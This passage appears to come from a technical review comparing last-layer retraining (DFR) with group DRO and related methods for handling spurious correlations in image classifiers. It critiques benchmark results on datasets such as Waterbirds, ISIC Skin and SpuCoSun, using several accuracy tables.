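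They attribute group DRO's advantage over DFR to its ability to change every layer and its use of the whole training set. Changing every layer can't be essential, because CFKD also trained only the last layer. On the symmetric Squares data, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% and CFKD reached 88.3% with the same frozen features, so the features already contained enough information for a much better classifier. Earlier experiments by Nguyen and colleagues also count against this explanation, since group DRO usually did better when it trained only the last layer than when it trained the whole network.

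The amount of data is a more plausible cause, although both methods had the same few minority images. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images to fit and beat group DRO by 4.1 points. But the test set has only about 150 images, so one or two of them could account for this lead.

Another cause is that the network had already memorised the images DFR used. On most datasets, it classified all 32 images correctly before retraining began, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. Delzer and Bender's version of DFR made this worse by fine-tuning the existing last layer without regularisation, instead of fitting a new one with an L1 penalty. Group DRO started from the same network but used a strong weight decay of 0.1. This shrinks the weights, which can undo a perfect fit and leave group DRO with errors to correct.

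The study tested a weakened form of DFR. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that reusing training images probably lowered DFR's scores, but explain that holding images back would have left the original network with even fewer minority examples. Their result still matters in practice, because someone with eight examples of a rare group may have no held-out set.

DFR also needed far less training than group DRO. It typically took a few epochs, while group DRO took several hundred and sometimes more than a thousand, although group DRO never ran for more than two hours on such small datasets. CFKD needed the most compute because it had to train an image generator and produce four altered versions of every image. It also used information that the other methods lacked, since its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. Delzer and Bender have both worked on CFKD, so the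 study is not an independent test of that method.

### Higher accuracy without less reliance on the spurious attribute

Even when DFR raises worst-group accuracy, the classifier may still use the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert examined this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) using ISIC Skin, a set of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Coloured patches appear on the skin in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. They created the missing group in the validation and test sets by pasting patches onto half of the malignant images. They then applied DFR to a pretrained ResNet-50, using 60 validation images per group.

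| Group | ERM | DFR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% | −16.6 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% | −4.2 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% | +21.5 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% | +33.6 |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% after retraining, but they measure it on the group that was worst under ERM, malignant lesions without a patch. After retraining, accuracy was lowest on benign lesions without a patch, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose only to 77.7%.

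The four accuracies also suggest that much of the gain had little to do with patches. Under ERM, the network did equally badly on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so the patch can't explain most of these errors. They are probably due to class imbalance, because only 12% of the training images are malignant. DFR balances the classes along with the groups, which makes the classifier predict "malignant" more often. That would raise accuracy on both malignant groups and lower it on both benign groups, as happened here.

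The gap in accuracy between images with and without a patch grew, from 0.6 to 12.8 points for malignant lesions and from 5.7 to 18.1 points for benign ones. In both classes, the classifier did better when a patch was present. One possible reason is that the pasted patches look different from the real ones. If so, the new last layer could have learned to associate pasted patches with malignant lesions and real patches with benign ones, which would raise accuracy on the test set.

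Le and colleagues inspected the classifier's weights and its activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. DFR had set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero, leaving about 80 of the 2,048 features. Some of the discarded neurons responded to patches or image borders, and some of the remaining ones responded only to the lesion. But DFR had also kept neurons that responded to both. One responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. In some benign images, the classifier's activation map still highlighted the patch after retraining, though less strongly than the lesion.

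Worst-group accuracy can miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature because it depends only on whether each prediction is right. Suppose a lesion adds 3 to the score for "malignant" and a patch subtracts 1. The total is 2, so the prediction is still right. If a fainter lesion adds only 0.5, the same patch brings the total to -0.5 and makes the prediction wrong. If the test set has few faint lesions, these errors will barely lower worst-group accuracy.

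The activation maps are weak evidence by themselves. Le and colleagues show only a few examples, don't count the mixed neurons and acknowledge that such maps may be inaccurate. Even with mixed neurons, the final score may not depend on the patch, because the last layer can cancel their response to it with neurons that detect only patches. Kirichenko and colleagues claimed only that DFR makes classifiers robust, not that it removes every trace of the spurious attribute.

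### Mixed features and attention

A direct test is to change the spurious part of an image and measure how much the output changes. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, did this with MNIST-CIFAR images, a version of Dominoes with a handwritten digit (the spurious attribute) above a photograph (the core feature). They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another image. If $E_{\text{core}}$ and $E_{\text{spu}}$ are the resulting changes in the output, the core effect percentage is the average of

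$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

A value of 75% means that changing the photograph typically affects the output three times as much as changing the digit. The value was 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. DFR therefore reduced reliance on the digit but didn't eliminate it.

Chew and Wang attribute the rest to average pooling, which turns a convolutional network's final feature maps into a vector. Each map records how strongly one feature responds at every position in the image, and pooling averages these responses. In their networks, the same map often responded to both the digit and the photograph, but at different positions. Averaging mixes the two responses, so the last layer can't separate them within that feature.

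Their method, deep attention reweighting (DAR), replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For feature $j$, with response $A_j(p)$ at position $p$, the pooled value is

$$h_j = \sum_p \alpha_j(p)\, A_j(p),$$

where a small attention module calculates the weights $\alpha_j(p)$ separately for each image. Suppose a map has only two positions, with a response of 4 to the photograph and 6 to the digit. Plain averaging gives 5, which falls to 2 if a different digit produces no response. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the value is 4.2 and falls only to 3.6. DAR trains the attention module and the last layer on balanced data and leaves the rest of the network frozen. It raised the core effect percentage to 95.2%.

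Chew and Wang then compared nine methods on six datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. Besides MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds and CelebA, these were Spawrious (computer-generated dogs on different backgrounds), SpuCoAnimals (birds and dogs on different backgrounds) and UrbanCars (cars with two spurious attributes, the background and a nearby object). DFR and DAR had 1,000 balanced images for retraining, and the other methods had the same images added to their training data. The scores are average accuracies over all minority examples, so they aren't comparable with worst-group accuracies:

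| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR | DAR's gain over DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 3.4 |
| Spawrious | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 1.3 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 | 3.9 |
| CelebA | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 | 2.6 |

DAR beat DFR on every dataset, by 2.7 points on average, although the gain on CelebA was smaller than DFR's standard deviation of 1.3 points. Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. Retraining both the final convolutional layer and the last layer involves many more parameters than DAR, but it helped less than DAR on SpuCoAnimals. DAR didn't help on coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels.

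Group DRO beat DFR on four of the six datasets, but by only 0.5 points on average. DAR beat group DRO on every dataset except Waterbirds, though by only 0.1 points on MNIST-CIFAR. Since DAR keeps the convolutional layers that ERM trained, its success is compatible with DFR's central claim that ERM learns usable core features. It also suggests that retraining in convolutional networks should include the pooling step.

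### Features that are missing

The last layer can't use a feature that the rest of the network hasn't learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this themselves by training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights. DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is barely better than guessing between two classes. With a pretrained network, the figure was 92.9%. The 4,795 training images were probably too few to teach the network much about the shapes of birds.

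This limits DFR, but it favours group DRO only if group DRO learns better features from the same images. Chew and Wang's networks also had no pretraining, and group DRO beat DFR by 3.4 points on Waterbirds. Their training set was about twice as large as the standard one, so the gap might differ on the original data. Still, the result suggests that the lack of pretraining hurts both methods.

A network can also lack a feature because it didn't need that feature to fit the training data. This may have happened in the Dominoes experiment, where networks trained on cars and trucks with a perfect spurious correlation showed little sign of having learned to recognise the vehicles.

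A perfect correlation doesn't always have this effect. In the ISIC Skin training data, a patch always meant that the lesion was benign, but more than half of the benign images had no patch. To tell those images from malignant ones, the network had to learn something about the lesions themselves. In the Dominoes images, by contrast, the digit alone was enough to classify every training example. Pretraining can also supply the missing features, as it did for the birds in Waterbirds.

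Group DRO can't solve the problem either, because without minority examples in the training data it has no minority losses to minimise. Yang and colleagues similarly found that when some attribute values were missing from training, balancing helped neither the feature extractor nor the classifier. Supporters of DFR can fairly argue that such cases call for better pretraining or new data. CFKD adds new data, and Delzer and Bender cite an earlier experiment in which CFKD reduced the bias even with empty minority groups.

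In other cases, the network may compute a useful feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore extended DFR to features from every layer. Their method, H2T-DFR, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained network with ERM.
2. Combine the features from all layers, fit a linear classifier to them on group-balanced data, and keep the features with the largest weights. A penalty drives all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together.
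3. Fit a new linear classifier to the selected features, again on balanced data.

With a ResNet-50 and five runs per method, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | DFR | H2T-DFR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0 (0.7) | 88.6 (0.5) | +2.6 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3 (2.6) | 69.7 (1.8) | +2.4 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 (0.4) | 90.9 (0.5) | −1.9 |

The gain on CelebA is much larger than the variation between runs, but it only brings the score to about the level that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with ordinary DFR. The gain on HAM10000 is less certain. The extra features hurt performance on Waterbirds, perhaps because the last layer of a pretrained network already represents birds well and more features give the classifier more ways to overfit.

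Hameed and colleagues also found that most of the selected features came from later layers. When they selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which may contain strong spurious features. These results give no reason to think that ERM networks routinely lose important core features before the last layer. The method might help more on data like Squares, where both features are simple differences in brightness. However, CFKD's high score on Squares shows that the last layer can be enough even there.

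### Slowly learned attributes and many groups

The standard image benchmarks have two classes and four groups. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues (a different team from Joshi, Pan and He) tested methods on datasets with up to four classes and 16 groups. They also varied how quickly a network learns the spurious attribute.

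For the second question, they built two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset of four kinds of scene with an inserted object as the spurious attribute. In 98.5% of the recreational scenes, for example, the object is a piece of sports equipment. In the fast version it is always a golf ball, which a network learns quickly. In the slow version it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, a mix that takes longer to learn.

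Methods that infer the groups did worse on the slow version. Worst-group accuracy for Just Train Twice fell from 63.5% on the fast version to 55.8% on the slow one. For SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, it fell from 66.3% to 62.2%. Both methods assume that the network relies almost entirely on the spurious attribute at first, so that its early errors or outputs reveal the groups. A network that learns the attribute slowly already uses some core features early in training, so the methods label more minority examples as majority ones.

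DFR doesn't infer groups, and its accuracy hardly changed. It reached 68.2% on the fast version, the highest score of any method there, and 67.3% on the slow one. Group DRO reached 64.7% and 65.5%.

The comparison across datasets includes progressive data expansion (PDE), which first trains on a small group-balanced subset and then gradually adds the remaining data. All networks were pretrained. The worst-group accuracies were:

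| Method | Waterbirds (4 groups) | CelebA (4) | UrbanCars (8) | SpuCoAnimals (8) | SpuCoSun, slow (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 | 78.7 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 29.3 |
| Group resampling | 88.1 | 88.6 | 82.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | 85.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
| DFR | 90.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 |

DFR beat group DRO on three of the five datasets and was within a point of it on the other two. Group resampling beat group DRO on every dataset except CelebA, although Joshi and colleagues state that it did so on all five. Group resampling has the same score and the same average accuracy on SpuCoAnimals as on SpuCoSun, which may be a copying error.

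Every method left a larger gap between average and worst-group accuracy on the datasets with more groups. For DFR, the gap was 2 to 3 points on the datasets with four groups and 11 to 14 points on those with more. Joshi and colleagues suggest that tuning becomes harder with more groups because accuracy has to be high on several minority groups at once. Group DRO also gave very different weights to minority groups of equal size in the same class, which may have led it to overfit to one of them. But the datasets also differ in their classes, images and spurious attributes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

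DFR remained competitive with methods that train the whole network, and it didn't need group labels for the training set. These results don't reveal a weakness specific to last-layer retraining, which fits Yang and colleagues' broader finding that balancing the classifier helps against spurious correlations but balancing the feature extractor does not. However, DFR was fitted to a balanced validation set, with about 100 images per group on SpuCoSun, and a rare group in a real application may not have that many.
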